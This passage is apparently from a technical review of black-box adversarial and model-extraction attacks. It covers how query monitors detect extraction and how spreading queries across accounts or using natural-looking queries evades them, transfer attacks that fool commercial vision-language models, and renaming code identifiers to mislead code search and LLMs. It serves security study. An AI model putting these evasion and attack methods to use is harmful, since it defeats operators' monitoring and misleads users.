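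A stricter threshold caught the fourth attack after 440 queries, but it also set off many false alarms on harmless pictures that a car might take as it approached a road sign. The distances between those pictures don't follow a bell curve either, because the pictures come in groups of near-copies and the groups are far apart. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting. They also estimated that an attacker who knew how it worked could avoid detection by sending three to ten extra queries for every useful one.

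PRADA works best against attackers who make new queries by altering old ones. Juuti and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers with large collections of natural photographs, whom PRADA detects poorly. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to the KnockoffNets attack, which queries a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary photographs from another collection. The generated photographs described earlier are probably just as hard for PRADA to detect.

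### Extraction in chatbot traffic

The newest evaluations of extraction detectors use text sent to language models, where the same difficulty arises. Attackers can take their queries from encyclopedia articles, reading-comprehension questions or medical topics, so each one looks like something a customer might ask. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore compared whole batches of 1,500 queries with past traffic. They measured the gap between a batch $X$ and a sample $Y$ of past queries by the maximum mean discrepancy:

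$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $k$ measures how similar two queries are in meaning, $x$ and $x'$ come from $X$, and $y$ and $y'$ come from $Y$. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, queries are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The result rises if a batch contains many queries on topics that are rare in past traffic.

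This detector recognised every batch that consisted entirely of extraction queries and raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless batches. A version of PRADA adapted to text recognised 77.8% of the extraction batches and raised false alarms on 7.3% of the harmless ones. When only 5% of a batch came from an attacker (75 queries in 1,500), detection rates fell to 59.0% for the new detector and 18.9% for PRADA.

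The low rate of false alarms may not hold in real traffic. Liu and colleagues drew their test batches and their reference sample from the same pools of harmless queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, October 2026) applied the same test to real chat logs, week by week. Thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 1% of weeks produced them in 11.6%. People's questions change from week to week, and groups of users often ask about the same thing at once, for instance when a class has homework due.

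Extraction can also involve many accounts. According to Khilar, Anthropic reported a campaign in 2026 that used about 24,000 accounts. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) found that PRADA's detection rate fell to 0% when an attack on a digit classifier came from several accounts. When the researchers pooled all accounts, only about 1% of PRADA's alarms were correct.

Khilar's monitor looks for groups of accounts whose topics depart from recent traffic in the same direction. In 17 weeks of logs set aside for a final test, it caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing. But the 50 attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts the monitor examined. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector Khilar tried caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms rare, and 50 accounts among 100,000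 would be only 0.05%.

More data would not remove one of the obstacles. Suppose that in a share π of weeks some harmless group behaves exactly like an extraction campaign. Any test that catches the campaign with probability $p$ will also raise an alarm on that group with probability $p$, which makes $\pi p$ false alarms per week. If the operator tolerates a rate of at most α, then

$$p \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

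If α is 1% and such a group appears in 5% of weeks, no test can catch more than 20% of campaigns. Such groups exist, for example when a customer runs a standard set of mathematics questions from several accounts. When Khilar simulated this with three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for real extraction.

Attackers who stayed hidden also gained less from the answers they collected. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign, and campaigns that avoided every detector improved it at most 42% as much as an easily detected one did. These results all concern text, and nobody has run a comparable test on image classifier traffic.

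### A visible search and a visible picture

An attack can be detected from its sequence of queries even if 10,000 of them produce a picture that nobody would suspect, or from obvious noise in the picture even if it took only one query. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared four score-based attacks that had to make a classifier label cats as dogs. They asked 127 people to rate how altered the pictures looked, and trained a detector for each attack to spot its pictures from patterns of fine and coarse detail. In the table, a detector score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

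| Attack | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA, smooth waves | 82.3% | 0.73 |
| ECLIPSE | 62.6% | 0.50 |
| SimBA, single pixels | 27.2% | 0.63 |
| Square Attack | 8.9% | 0.96 |

Square Attack was one of the two attacks that needed the fewest queries, but its pictures were the easiest for both people and the detector to recognise. More than half of the ratings for them were "very much visible". ECLIPSE, the researchers' own attack, uses a surrogate to choose where to change the picture. The detector couldn't tell its pictures from unaltered ones, but the attack needed a median of 8,125 queries, which gives a stateful detector far more queries to examine. SimBA with smooth waves needed relatively few queries and looked best to people, but the detector caught 47% of its pictures with no false alarms.

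The survey allowed changes of up to 0.05 and the detector's test allowed up to 0.1, so the two columns don't describe the same images. The survey also asked people to look for alterations, which probably made them more suspicious than a moderator scrolling through uploads would be.

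## Defences that stop one route and not the other

Stateful detection works against attackers who send many similar queries but misses those who prepare everything offline. Defences that change the model or its answers can also block only one route, and some make another route easier.

### The learning rate

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied settings that every operator has to choose. The most important was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's parameters. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at fifteen learning rates and attacked them in two ways, limiting perturbations to 8/255. The transfer attack used adversarial examples made on ten surrogates with various architectures. The direct attack was Square Attack, with up to 500 queries per picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures that a single network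 labelled correctly.

| Learning rate | Unaltered pictures | After transfer attack | After Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |

As the learning rate changed, robustness to the transfer attack and robustness to Square Attack moved in opposite directions. Accuracy changed most for a group of three networks, each trained on its own third of the data, with their outputs averaged. Depending on the learning rate, the group's accuracy ranged from 2% to 66% under the transfer attack and from 20% to 48% under Square Attack. Other settings had similar but less consistent effects. For example, weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero during training, and weaker decay helped against transfer while stronger decay tended to help against Square Attack.

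On ImageNet, a low learning rate did more harm than good. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 69% to 47% and under Square Attack from 34% to 12%.

A budget of 500 queries is also small, so the Square Attack figures partly measure how quickly the search succeeds. An attacker with more queries would probably fool all these models more often.

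### Smooth and rough models

Zimmer and Karame explain both effects by how smooth the model is. The rougher the model, the more abruptly its gradient can change as the picture changes. They measure roughness by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Training with a high learning rate tends to end in flatter regions of the loss, where the model also responds more smoothly to its input. They confirmed on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that lower learning rates produced rougher models.

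For direct attacks, the argument uses a lower limit on the size of the change δ that an attacker needs:

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at the original picture and $c$ is how much the loss must rise before the label changes. If $c$ is 1 and the gradient has length 10, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.08 when σ is 10, but the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.02 when σ is 40. A rough model may therefore have adversarial examples closer to the original, although the weaker guarantee doesn't prove that it does.

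For transfer, they derive an upper limit on the chance that an example fools both models. The victim's part of it is

$$\frac{\xi}{L_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

where ξ is the victim's average loss on normal data, $L_{\min}$ its smallest loss for any wrong label, $B$ the greatest length of its gradient, and $S$ the highest cosine between its gradient and the surrogate's. A larger σ makes the denominator smaller and so raises the limit. Taken alone, then, roughness would allow more transfer, and the protection has to come from a lower $S$.

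With a surrogate trained at the default learning rate, the median cosine between its gradients and the victim's did fall, from about 0.25 to nearly 0, as the victim's learning rate decreased. But putting those medians into the formula changes the bracket only from 1.79 to 1.71. The measured cosines are better evidence for the explanation than the limit is.

### The compromise

The researchers then searched 100 combinations of settings for each type of model, looking for high accuracy on unaltered pictures and good robustness to whichever attack did more damage. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, again as percentages of correct labels.

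| Model | Unaltered pictures | After transfer attack | After Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, average of earlier settings | 92 | 8 | 28 |
| One network, chosen settings | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Five networks with separate data, chosen settings | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| One network, adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

For a single network, almost all the improvement was against transfer attacks. Splitting the data between several networks gave a better balance between the two routes, probably because an example that fools one network may not fool the others.

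The chosen settings shortened training to an average of 41 passes through the data, from 186. But the transfer results depend on the attacker not adapting. All ten surrogates used default settings, and an attacker who suspected a low learning rate could train surrogates with one too. Zimmer and Karame did not test this, but similar experiments with adversarial training suggest that it could work.

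### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, the operator repeatedly attacks the model during training and trains it to label the resulting adversarial examples correctly. With θ for the parameters and $L$ for the loss, the aim is to find

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

so that even the worst change within the limit does little harm.

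In 2019 experiments on hybrid attacks, Suya and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with examples made on three ordinary surrogates. Only 10.1% transferred, even though any wrong label counted as a success. Against an ordinary model, 63.6% transferred in a harder test that required a specific wrong label. When they used two adversarially trained surrogates instead, the transfer rate against the adversarially trained model rose to 40.7%.

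The matching surrogates also gave direct searches a better start. Together with the direct transfers, starting from their failed candidates cut the number of queries NES needed by 32.1%, compared with 0.7% for ordinary surrogates. But the attacker has to guess which kind of victim is behind the interface. Attacks from the adversarially trained surrogates transferred to the ordinary model only 18.4% of the time, and none of the 31 combinations of surrogates that the researchers tried worked well against both victims.

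Adversarial training made direct attacks harder too. Against the adversarially trained model, NES without surrogates succeeded on 38.1% of pictures, using 7,371 queries per success. In targeted attacks on the ordinary model, it succeeded on 98.8%, using 1,091 queries per success.

### Black-box attacks on current robust models

*RobustBlack* repeated this kind of test on ImageNet with newer attacks and much stronger defences. It limited perturbations to 4/255, a quarter of the usual 16/255. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the transfer attack LGV succeeded 90.1% of the time and BASES, the search over surrogate weights, 81.1%. The table shows attack success rates against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and against Swin-L, a large transformer with one of the best defences available. For comparison, it includes AutoAttack, a standard test that uses the victim's own gradient.

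| Attack | Main source of information | ResNet-50, adversarially trained (%) | Swin-L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | victim's gradient | 43.8 | 26.0 |
| Square Attack | victim's scores | 16.1 | 8.7 |
| SignFlip | victim's labels | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| TREMBA | surrogates and scores | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| BASES | surrogates and scores | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| LGV | surrogate only | 2.9 | 1.0 |

Attacks that relied on ordinary surrogates almost stopped working, while Square Attack held up best. On both models, AutoAttack found many adversarial examples within the perturbation limit that the black-box attacks missed.

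A defence that combined a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second among the models tested against AutoAttack. Yet several transfer attacks, and BASES, fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect this happened because the attackers' ordinary surrogates resembled the defence's ordinary network.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an even bigger gap in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier by rewarding correct guesses, which left it with small, unstable gradients. Under projected gradient descent using the model's own gradient, its accuracy was 56%, compared with 5% for a normally trained network. Examples made on a normally trained surrogate reduced its accuracy to 8%, and Square Attack reduced it to 12%. The training had made adversarial examples harder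 to find with the model's own gradient but had not removed them.

### Robust models as surrogates

When *RobustBlack* gave attackers robust surrogates, success rates against robust victims rose by about six percentage points on average. BASES improved from 1.26% to 12.55% on Swin-L, although its new surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller version of the victim with the same defence. Robust surrogates made attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 much less successful, and the success rate of BASES fell from 81.1% to 17.9%.

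*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) reached a different conclusion about ordinary victims. It reports attacks from four small surrogates on eight larger ImageNet models, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on the adversarial examples, so lower figures mean better attacks.

| Surrogates | Ordinary victims (%) | Adversarially trained victims (%) |
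|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88 | 48.09 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58 | 13.16 |

In Awad and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of victim. Their results probably differ from those in *RobustBlack* because the surrogates were not equally robust. Awad and colleagues trained with changes of only 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, while *RobustBlack* used heavily defended surrogates and a limit of 4/255. Mild adversarial training may steer a surrogate towards features that most models use, such as an ostrich's head and legs, without making it too different from an ordinary model.

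Awad and colleagues warn that publishing robust models could therefore help attackers. Their figures support this for victim models with similar training, but the 13.16% also reflects an attack that made changes eight times larger than those used in training. These models were only about 59% to 69% accurate on unaltered photographs.

### Noise in the answers

An operator can also randomly alter each picture before classifying it, without changing the model. Cheng and colleagues tested one such defence, which randomly resizes and pads every input, when they evaluated P-RGF, the attack that biases its random directions towards a surrogate's gradient. The table shows success rates for attacks with up to 10,000 queries per picture.

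| Defence | Random directions (%) | P-RGF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Inception-v3) | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| Random resizing and padding | 19.5 | 60.4 |
| JPEG compression | 41.5 | 61.4 |
| Guided denoiser | 50.3 | 51.4 |

If the defence changes the picture differently each time, part of the difference in loss before and after a nudge comes from the defence. The smaller the nudge's effect, the more easily this noise hides it.

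Suppose a nudge along the victim's gradient would raise the loss by 1, and the noise in each comparison is about 0.004. In an image with 270,000 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{270{,}000}$, or about 0.0019, with the gradient. A nudge of the same size in that direction changes the loss by about 0.0019, which is less than half the noise. If a surrogate supplies a direction with a cosine of 0.05, the nudge changes the loss by 0.05, about twelve times the noise.

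With 50 random directions, this noise reduces the expected cosine of the estimate from about 0.014 to 0.006. To compensate, the attacker would need more than five times as many queries. The noise also makes the victim's gradient look longer than it is, so a P-RGF attacker would estimate the surrogate's cosine at about 0.022 instead of 0.05. That is still above 0.019, the threshold for using the surrogate alone, and the surrogate's direction contains no noise from the victim.

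These numbers are illustrative, but the results fit the explanation. The guided denoiser, a network that tries to remove adversarial changes, adds no randomness, and P-RGF had almost no advantage against it. Part of P-RGF's advantage may also come from the way Cheng and colleagues smoothed the surrogate's gradient for the defended models to help it transfer.

Simple pixel noise can disrupt direct attacks. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested this defence against eight attacks and found that a small amount of noise stopped most of them with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that the protection depends on how large the defender's noise is compared with the changes the attacker makes to the input to estimate the slope of the loss. An attacker can make larger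 changes, but the estimate is then less accurate where the loss curves.

An offline attacker doesn't estimate gradients on the victim, so the noise can't mislead the search. The finished image still has to fool the victim after the random changes, but the transfer method DIM already computes its gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image.

### Returning only labels

Withholding confidence scores is an even simpler defence. It stops attacks such as Square Attack and P-RGF from working in their usual form, and *PredCoin* (2021) describes the score-based gradient estimator as ineffective and wasteful in this setting. But an attacker can switch to a decision-based attack such as RayS, and having to switch is a serious handicap mainly when the attack is targeted.

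Attacks on ready-made surrogates don't use the victim's scores, so this defence doesn't affect them. Among hybrid attacks, BASES needs scores to adjust its weights, while Prior-OPT and Dispersed Sampling work with labels.

Extraction is less efficient but still possible when a model returns only labels, as in Shi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) even recovered functionally equivalent copies of its target models from labels alone, though the resources required limit the method to fairly small networks.

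Some operators may prefer to return scores but distort them. *The best defense is a good offense* (Kilcher and Hofmann, 2017) proposed slight changes to the scores that would spoil a surrogate's training without affecting ordinary customers. If such a defence leaves the top label unchanged, an attacker can get round it by ignoring the scores and training on the labels, as *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) points out.

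Randomly returning wrong labels doesn't stop extraction either. According to *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), if an operator flips each label with probability ρ, the number of labels needed to learn a linear classifier grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-2\rho)^2$. If one label in ten is flipped, the attacker needs about 56% more labels. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested the same 10% rate on models that classify nodes in a graph and found that its extraction method still outperformed the alternatives. At that rate, ordinary customers would also get a deliberately wrong answer to one query in ten.

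## The same choice for language, code and vision-language models

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who holds the model can compute a gradient for these numbers, but a small step along it almost always leads to numbers that match no token. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) note in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that gradients are therefore harder to use directly on text than on images.

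### Swapping one word for another

The gradient can still show which words are worth trying. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_{t'}$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the score that the attacker wants to raise. The swap then changes the score by roughly

$$(e_{t'}-e_t)\cdot g$$

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers (real ones have hundreds), that the token "tab" has the embedding $(1, 0)$, and that $g = (0.2, 0.5)$. Replacing "tab" with "load", at $(0, 2)$, should raise the score by $-0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8$. Replacing it with "row", at $(2, 0)$, should raise it by only 0.2. These estimates can be far off because a swap is a large jump, so the attacker has to test the best candidates on the model.

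An offline attacker can rank the whole vocabulary this way with one gradient, but a direct attacker has no gradient and must query the model for each swap. Language services usually charge by the token, so a longer text costs more per query and also has more words to replace. If the attacker tries the same number of swaps for every word, doubling the length of the text quadruples the cost. A hybrid attacker can shortlist words with a local model and pay to test only those.

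A direct attacker also needs a score to improve. Language models compute a probability for every possible next token, and if the service returns these probabilities, an attacker can use them as they would an image classifier's confidence scores. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for the tokens in a customer's own input around September 2023. In March 2024 it changed another feature that had let attackers reconstruct them. Attackers could still infer the probabilities in May 2024, but at a much higher cost. Hiding them therefore made direct and hybrid attacks more expensive but still possible, and it did not stop attacks prepared offline.

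Companies that sell embeddings can't hide their scores in the same way, because the embeddings are the product. A customer who has the embeddings of two texts can calculate exactly how similar they are.

### Renaming variables to mislead a code search

Many code search tools convert a programmer's question and every stored piece of code into embeddings, then list the code whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, tried to push irrelevant code up that list. (This is a different Wang from the one behind the image benchmark.) An attacker could use the same method to promote malicious code if the search tool indexes it, for example from a public repository.

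The attack changes only the names of variables and functions, so the program still does the same thing. This restriction replaces a perturbation limit. For each name, the attacker picks new tokens using the sum of the gradient estimate above and a smaller bonus for tokens that resemble a word in the question. The new names must also keep the old style, such as words joined by underscores. After five rounds, the attacker keeps the version that the surrogate rates most similar to the question.

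In one example, the question was "fastest way to load data" and the code wrote a table to a file. The attack renamed the function from "write_fits" to "load_fast", among other changes. The code's similarity to the question rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on the surrogate, CodeT5+, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger.

Wang and colleagues repeated this with 20,000 pairs of a question and a code snippet, half in Python and half in C++. They used two surrogates, CodeT5+ and OASIS, and tested the results on other models, including Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model. The table shows how many snippets became more similar to the question and the average change in similarity, multiplied by 100.

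| Surrogate | Tested on | Python, share that rose | Python, average change | C++, share that rose | C++, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | OASIS | 99.0% | 18.2 | 98.3% | 13.1 |
| CodeT5+ | Nomic-embed-code | 99.0% | 39.3 | 98.0% | 24.7 |
| CodeT5+ | Voyage-code-3 | 99.0% | 27.1 | 98.5% | 14.0 |
| OASIS | CodeT5+ | 96.7% | 23.2 | 93.6% | 12.8 |
| OASIS | Nomic-embed-code | 98.0% | 28.4 | 96.1% | 15.8 |
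| OASIS | Voyage-code-3 | 98.1% | 19.0 | 95.1% | 8.8 |

The paper reports a share of over 95% in every combination, but the share in one combination is 93.6%. It rises to 95.7% when counting only snippets that had also improved on the surrogate.

A snippet's effect on the surrogate also predicted fairly well its effect on the other model. The correlation between the two changes was 0.58 to 0.64 for CodeT5+ and 0.69 to 0.88 for OASIS. An attacker could therefore make many snippets and publish only those that work best on the surrogate.

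These transfer rates are far higher than most of those for images, probably because much of the attack doesn't depend on the surrogate's gradient. When the researchers ignored the gradient and chose names only for their resemblance to the question, the average change on Nomic-embed-code fell only from 39.3 to 35.4. It fell to 22.7 when they used the gradient but ignored the resemblance. All these models seem to favor code that shares words with the question, and an attacker hardly needs a surrogate to discover this.

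### A thousand calls or 10.8 million

Wang and colleagues also compared the offline attack with CodeAttack, a direct method, on 1,000 Python pairs and Voyage-code-3. The offline attack raised the similarity of all 1,000 snippets, by 28.0 on average, and used one call to Voyage per finished snippet. CodeAttack raised the similarity of 907, by 5.2 on average, and used about 10.8 million calls. Assuming, for illustration, 200 tokens per call and $0.10 per million tokens, the calls would cost $216 for CodeAttack and $0.02 for the offline attack. The offline attack also needed about 47 minutes on one graphics processor.

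However, CodeAttack is a weak baseline here. Its inventors designed it to fool classifiers, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it. A direct attack that started with words from the question would probably do much better with far fewer calls.

### From higher similarity to a higher rank

A snippet can become more similar to a question and still rank below the right answer. Mean reciprocal rank, the usual measure of search quality, scores each question 100 if the right answer comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on, then averages the scores. When Wang and colleagues altered a tenth of the irrelevant snippets for each question, Voyage-code-3's score fell from 87.1 to 9.5 and Nomic-embed-code's from 83.0 to 6.0. But the collection held 500 snippets, so about 50 altered snippets competed with each right answer.

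A second test gave the attacker much less to work with, using 20 questions, a shared collection of 500 snippets, and one altered snippet per question. Nomic-embed-code's score fell from 81.2 to 66.8, about the drop expected if the altered snippet took first place from the right answer for six of the 20 questions. The right answer stayed in the top five as often as before. The test did not include Voyage-code-3.

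The altered code also misled general-purpose language models. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro were given a description and had to choose the matching function from a set of candidates. Altering two of the wrong candidates reduced their accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. On Python, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 96% to 81%. It fell only to 93% when the attacker ignored naming style, although ignoring it made no difference with the embedding models. Odd-looking names apparently make a model that reads the code less likely to choose the altered function, so an attacker has to keep the text plausible to the victim model as well as to people.

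Retraining CodeT5+ on a mixture of altered and ordinary code reduced the average change caused by the existing snippets from 39.9 to 4.0. A new attack made on the retrained model still caused an average change of 34.7. As with adversarially trained image classifiers, the protection depends largely on the attacker using the wrong surrogate.

### Spam and sensitive information

Offline attacks on text classifiers have had more mixed results. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) trained each surrogate for the victim's task but on a different collection of texts, then made one altered version of each text without querying the victim. The victims misclassified 54.6% and 43.3% of the altered texts in two tests on detecting sensitive information, but only 5.1% and 0.7% in two tests on spam.

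Five direct attacks that swap letters or words did worse, with success rates of at most 3.4% in these four tests. But Na and colleagues allowed them only ten queries per text, too few to try one swap for each word of a long sentence. The offline attack also made larger changes, since it replaced the second half of each text.

### Pictures for vision-language models

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can go back to small changes in pixel values. These models usually answer in sentences, and success then means that the victim describes a picture as if it showed something else. The attacker chooses a second picture, $x_t$, that shows what the victim should describe, and looks for a change δ to the original $x_s$ that maximises

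$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}\left(E_i(x_s+\delta),\,E_i(x_t)\right)$$

within the perturbation limit. The surrogates $E_1, \dots, E_M$ are public image encoders, networks such as CLIP that turn pictures into embeddings.

The newest test of this targeted offline attack is *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, November 2026), which used five encoders and sent the finished pictures to three commercial models. Each model briefly described the altered picture and the one it was meant to resemble. Another language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as success. The researchers ran the attack once from random noise and once from a starting change produced by SPARK, a network they had trained for this purpose. The table shows success rates on 1,000 pairs of pictures from each collection.

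| Victim | ImageNet, random start (%) | ImageNet, SPARK start (%) | ObjectNet, random start (%) | ObjectNet, SPARK start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9 | 36.8 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 | 50.7 | 28.3 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
| Average of six open models | 72.6 | 76.2 | 53.6 | 59.6 |

The commercial models were harder to fool on average, but Claude Opus 5.5 was about as easy to fool as the open ones. SPARK saves computation only for an attacker who alters many pictures. Shahgir and colleagues estimate that, with five encoders, the attacker must alter about 22,000 pictures before the savings match the computation used to train it.

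Against the open models, the attack from a random start with three encoders succeeded 61.6% of the time with changes of 16/255, but only 22.5% with changes of 8/255. The rates also depend on which language model judges the results. When a more lenient one judged the same descriptions from the open models, the average success rate rose from 72.6% to 82.4%.

Other recent work also found commercial models harder to fool. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that plain transfer works less well on them and attributes this to larger differences between surrogate and victim. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which altered both pictures and their captions, found small models in the GPT-5 series more robust than those in the GPT-4.1 series.

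### Are queries to the victim worth it?

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compares attacks with and without queries on slightly older commercial models. Its method, VISTA, covers parts of a picture with grey squares and records how a model's answers change. The attacker then concentrates the perturbation on the parts that most affect the answers, using gradients from public encoders. VISTA-Victim queries the victim, while VISTA-Proxy queries Qwen3-VL, an open model on the attacker's own machine. The table gives success rates on 100 pairs of pictures.

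| Attack | Queries to victim per picture | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini-3.5-Flash (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 97 | 85 | 70 |
| AttackVLM with queries | 800 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Querying the victim gained only four to six percentage points over querying the open model, a difference that could be chance with 100 pictures. The attacker could learn most of what it needed to know about the victim from a public model. It achieved the large gain on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 20% to 64%, without querying that model.

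AttackVLM is the only attack in the table that uses the victim's answers to adjust the picture step by step. It dates from 2023 and used a single encoder as its surrogate, so its failure doesn't show that a modern search would also fail.

These success rates look much higher than those in the November study partly because a similarity rating of 0.3 counted as a success. At 0.5, VISTA-Victim's rates drop to 69%, 59% and 31%. The lower threshold has some support, since three people who judged 300 of VISTA-Proxy's results counted 77.7% as successes, compared with 79.3% for the automatic rating.

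The 121 queries cost 15 to 21 cents per picture, depending on the victim model, so money is a minor obstacle. But the queries contain dozens of near-copies of one picture, the pattern that stateful detectors are designed to detect.

### Chatbots

Attacks can transfer very poorly between chatbots when the surrogate is a bad match for the victim. Hayase and colleagues cite an early study in which attacks prepared on Vicuna, an open model, succeeded on Claude only 2% of the time. They propose querying the victim directly instead, with or without a local model to screen candidate attacks.

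### What OpenAI does about suspicious accounts

Whether an attacker can send many queries also depends on how the provider treats the account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies that build on its models to send a safety identifier for each end user with their requests, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person without disrupting the company's other customers.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a high-confidence policy violation blocks the user's identifier, and all later GPT-5 requests with that identifier return an error. OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, and it tells companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

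A similar rule covers cybersecurity. If suspicious activity passes set thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the models concerned, and requests then return an error. The suspension can apply to one user if the customer sends user identifiers, and otherwise to the whole organisation. Customers who think a block is a mistake can send OpenAI the request's details, but a thumbs-down rating on an answer won't immediately lift an account-level check.

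These penalties discourage queries that might be flagged, much as account closures do on a social network. But OpenAI names risky work in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity as the grounds for them. Renamed variables or a hundred versions of a butterfly photograph would not obviously qualify, so a direct attack with harmless-looking material might run for a long time before these particular rules stopped it.

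## When a copy repays the queries spent on it

An attacker who can keep sending harmless-looking queries from an account still has to decide how to use them. Training a copy of the victim model takes many queries before the first success, so it is worthwhile only if the attacker then uses the copy to alter enough pictures.

### The break-even point

Let $E$ be the number of queries needed to train the copy, $p$ the transfer rate, and $q$ the average number of queries per success in a direct attack. An offline attacker has to submit $1/p$ finished pictures, on average, for each success. Over $N$ successes, the cost of each is therefore

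$$\frac{E}{N} + \frac{1}{p}$$

queries. This is less than $q$ once

$$N > \frac{E}{q - 1/p}$$

In their 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, Suya and colleagues measured both $q$ and $p$. NES needed 1,091 queries per success, and 63.6% of the examples made on surrogates transferred, so $1/p$ is about 1.6. Each success with the copy therefore saves about 1,089 queries. If the copy took 10,000 queries to train, the total saved exceeds that number at the tenth success.

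The attacker can also use the copy in a hybrid attack, starting a search from each example that fails to transfer. In the same experiments, this took 340 queries per success, 751 fewer than the direct attack. The table shows how many successes the attacker needs before either use of the copy takes fewer total queries than direct search.

| Queries to train the copy | Successes needed, offline | Successes needed, hybrid |
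|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 14 |
| 200,000 | 184 | 267 |
| 4,000,000 | 3,672 | 5,327 |

Oliynyk and colleagues used 10,000 queries to train copies on generated photographs in *Attackers Can Do Better*, and Shi and colleagues used up to 200,000 to do the same. The third budget is the minimum that Suya and colleagues' survey gives for DisGUIDE, an extraction method that trains its own image generator. An attacker can't save queries by stopping DisGUIDE early. In Shi and colleagues' tests, its copy labelled only 12.57% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with 5,000 queries, while guessing among the ten labels would get about 10%.

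These inputs come from different studies, and the 63.6% comes from ready-made surrogates that already did the victim's task, not from extracted ones. The closest figure for an extracted surrogate is 70.72%, which Shi and colleagues reached in targeted attacks after 150,000 label-only queries. At that rate and budget, the copy breaks even after 138 successes. Their perturbation limit was tighter than the one in the 2019 experiments (8 brightness steps against about 13), but the 2019 attacks had to produce the label the victim considered least likely. These estimates are precise enough to distinguish a break-even point of ten successes from one of several thousand, but not from one of twenty.

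### The transfer rate matters less than the direct attack

If $p$ fell from 63.6% to 3.4% and nothing else changed, $1/p$ would rise from 1.6 to 29, and a copy that took 10,000 queries to build would still make up for them after ten successes. But the attacker would need about 294 pictures to get those ten successes, instead of about 16.

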